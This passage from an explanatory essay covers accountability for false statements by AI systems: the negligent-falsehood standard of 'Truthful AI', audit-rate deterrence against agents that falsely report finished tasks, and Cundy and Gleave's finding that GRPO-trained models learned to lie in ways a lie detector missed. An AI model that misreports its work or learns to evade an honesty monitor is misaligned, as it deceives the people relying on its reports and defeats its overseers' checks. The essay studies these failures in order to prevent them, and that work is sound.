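The chairs asked the 123 for a version history showing what they wrote before and after using AI. The chairs acknowledge that this puts the burden of proof on the authors, but argue that the research community shouldn't have to do the work of distinguishing careful AI use from careless use.

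The third row is harder to defend. An author who truthfully denies using AI loses the right to appeal at a score of 50%, while one who admits some use can score 79% without being rejected if there is no other evidence against them. The denial is strong evidence of dishonesty if the detector is right, but an honest author who used no AI would make the same denial. The chairs cite audits that put the detector's false-alarm rate below 0.1%. None of the 159 papers they tested from 2022, before ChatGPT, scored 50% or more, though that result alone is consistent with a false-alarm rate of almost 2%. If the detector is as good as the audits suggest, few authors would win an appeal, and hearing appeals from all 22 would take little time.

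### Negligent falsehoods

These conferences judge people for what their AI systems wrote. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes a standard for the systems themselves, which is to avoid *negligent falsehoods*. A negligent falsehood is a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The judges would consider what information the system had, what AI systems of the time could understand, and how much certainty people expect on that subject. They would not consider why the system made the statement.

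If an agent reports a refund because the payment system wrongly confirmed it, the statement is false but the agent wasn't negligent. But an agent that says it ran tests when its own record shows that it didn't has been negligent, even if nobody can show that it meant to deceive.

The researchers chose this standard over honesty, which would require a system to say only what it believes. They thought a system's beliefs would be too hard to establish, and that an honesty rule could reward developers for building systems that believe convenient falsehoods. Current lie detectors perform poorly, which supports the concern about establishing beliefs.

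Certification bodies would apply the standard by testing systems before release, and adjudication bodies would apply it to statements challenged afterwards. The system's developers could present evidence, and the judges would publish much of their reasoning, treat many verdicts as provisional and keep re-examining them. Sanctions would increase sharply with the severity of the falsehood and would apply to whoever caused it, either the developer or whoever instructed the system. Neither would be sanctioned if the system had good reason to trust a source that turned out to be wrong.

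Evans and colleagues worry most about wrong verdicts. A government or company that controlled the judges could use them for censorship or propaganda, and even well-meaning judges could entrench a mistaken consensus. The researchers therefore want the judges to target only egregious falsehoods and to avoid relying heavily on precedent. On a disputed question, such as how minimum wages affect employment, a system could take either side if it made the uncertainty clear. These safeguards would reduce the damage from a biased verdict, but they wouldn't stop a determined government from appointing the judges. The researchers consider courts, Wikipedia and prediction markets as possible models, but leave open which institution would best resist such pressure.

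Comparing a system with others of its time also leaves a gap in the standard, because leading models from different companies often make the same mistakes, as the experiments on panels of judges showed. If every current system would have made the same false statement, a judge might conclude that none could have avoided it and excuse them all. Customers would still need someone to correct the statement, so a finding of "not negligent" should rule out a penalty but not a correction.

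### How much auditing deters a false declaration

Penalties can also prevent later falsehoods. Suppose a supplier gains $10 whenever its agent falsely reports a finished task, because the company pays for it. If an audit exposes the falsehood, the supplier loses $100. An audit detects 90% of the false declarations it examines. False reports stop being profitable when the company audits at least this share of reports:

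gain / (detection rate × loss if caught) = 10 / (0.90 × 100) ≈ 11%

Economists call this kind of problem *costly state verification*, a term from Robert Townsend's 1979 work on contracts in which one side knows the facts and the other must pay to learn them. A lender, for example, typically examines a borrower's accounts only when the borrower claims to be unable to repay. The company should similarly check mainly claims of success, because a supplier gains nothing by falsely admitting failure.

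The company also controls part of what a supplier gains from a false report. If it deducts $10 from the supplier's pay for each task an agent admits it didn't finish, a false report saves the supplier $10. Halving the deduction to $5 halves the necessary audit rate to 5.6%. If the company punishes honest admissions as severely as the false reports it catches, suppliers have little reason to let their agents admit unfinished work.

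False alarms weaken deterrence because an honest supplier is sometimes penalized too. The formula must therefore use Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, in place of the detection rate. With the company's usual check, J is 0.80 and the necessary audit rate rises to 12.5%. At that rate, about 119 of the company's 9,500 true reports would lead to a penalty. If J were 0.10, the company would have to audit every report.

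Requiring three independent flags for a penalty solves most of this problem. It lowers the detection rate to 73% and the false-alarm rate to 0.1%. The company then has to audit 13.7% of reports, and only about one true report leads to a penalty. Requiring stronger evidence for blame therefore weakens deterrence surprisingly little here.

A heavier penalty would reduce the audit rate further, to 1.1% at $1,000 under the original formula. But a small supplier may be unable to pay that much, and each mistaken penalty would do ten times as much harm.

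*Inspection games*, which model the choices of both the inspector and the inspected, show why the company has to commit to an audit rate. Suppose an audit costs $15 and catching a false report saves $400. If fewer than 15 / (0.90 × 400), or 4.2%, of reports are false, audits cost more than they immediately save. But if the company stopped auditing at that point, false reports would become profitable again. If both sides kept adjusting, the model predicts that about 4.2% of reports would be false. A heavier penalty wouldn't change that share, because the company would audit less. To keep the share below 4.2%, the company has to continue auditing even when it finds almost no false reports.

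### When deterrence doesn't fit an AI system

The calculation assumes that someone knows which declarations are false, cares about the penalty and can change what happens next. A supplier may meet these conditions, but a deployed model often doesn't. It has no money to lose, and a penalty won't affect its later behaviour unless someone retrains it or changes its instructions. Many of its false reports are also mistakes that bring it no gain. For such a model, the audit rate should depend on what the audits find and correct.

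A supplier that can't tell which reports are false will treat penalties as a cost of doing business. It may respond by testing its agents better, or by having them make vaguer claims that nobody can prove false. The company should therefore also count the specific, checkable claims the agents make.

A model in training responds to incentives, because training makes behaviour that scores well more common. But it can also learn which falsehoods the check misses. Training can therefore lower the detection rate, which is fixed in the audit formula.

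### Training with a lie detector

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested whether a lie detector makes models honest or teaches them to avoid detection. They built 65,000 simulated conversations, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the facts. They used 5% of these to train a detector that reads a model's internal activity.

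The detector then helped to label the rest. The researchers simulated human raters who tend to prefer a lie unless the detector exposes it. Their summary, *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), reports that these raters preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time, and the truth to a detected lie 88% of the time. The researchers used these preferences to train small Llama models with two methods. In GRPO, the model writes its own answers during training and learns from their scores, so it can discover new ways to score well. In DPO, it learns only from the existing pairs of answers.

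These are three of the trained models:

| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Answers that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, GRPO models generally lied in more than 85% of their answers. DPO models gradually became more deceptive as the detector got worse, but lied in less than 25% of their answers at realistic detection rates. When the researchers tested models against the detector setting used in training, the detector almost never caught the ones that lied.

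The GRPO model trained against the 57% detector learned to tell the kinds of lies that the detector missed, whereas the simple deterrence model would have predicted honesty in all three cases. An undetected lie earned a reward of 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. Compared with telling the truth, a lie gained one point if it succeeded and lost two if the detector caught it, so lying would no longer earn more than the truth once the detector caught a third of lies. This calculation assumes that the AI model picks its lies at random.

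Cundy and Gleave also found that models trained with GRPO stayed more honest when training penalised them for moving away from the original model, which was already fairly honest. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, strengthening this penalty reduced the share of deceptive answers from as much as 95% to 25% or less. The penalty's strength mattered much less when the detector caught about 91% of lies.

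The same detector caught 68% of lies when its threshold was set for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and 91% when it was set for 1%. A developer who wanted as few false alarms as possible would have chosen the first setting, which is in the range where GRPO produced mostly models that lied. In this design, a false alarm only sends a truthful answer to a more careful human rater, while a missed lie becomes an example for the model to imitate. The threshold for training should therefore usually be much lower than the threshold for blaming someone. The researchers recommend a detection rate above 90%.

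The experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters and a single data set, and every lie contradicted facts in the conversation. The detection rate at which models turn deceptive will probably differ in other settings. A more capable model might learn to evade a detector from fewer missed lies, so a detection rate of 90% may not be high enough for it.

Cundy and Gleave also recommend monitoring the trained model with a detector that wasn't used in training. The fictional company needs the same precaution if its supplier retrains agents on the company's flags. A fall in the flag rate could mean that the agents have become more truthful or have learned to pass the check. To find out which, the company should keep a second check secret from the supplier and have experts examine a random sample of the reports that pass the first one.
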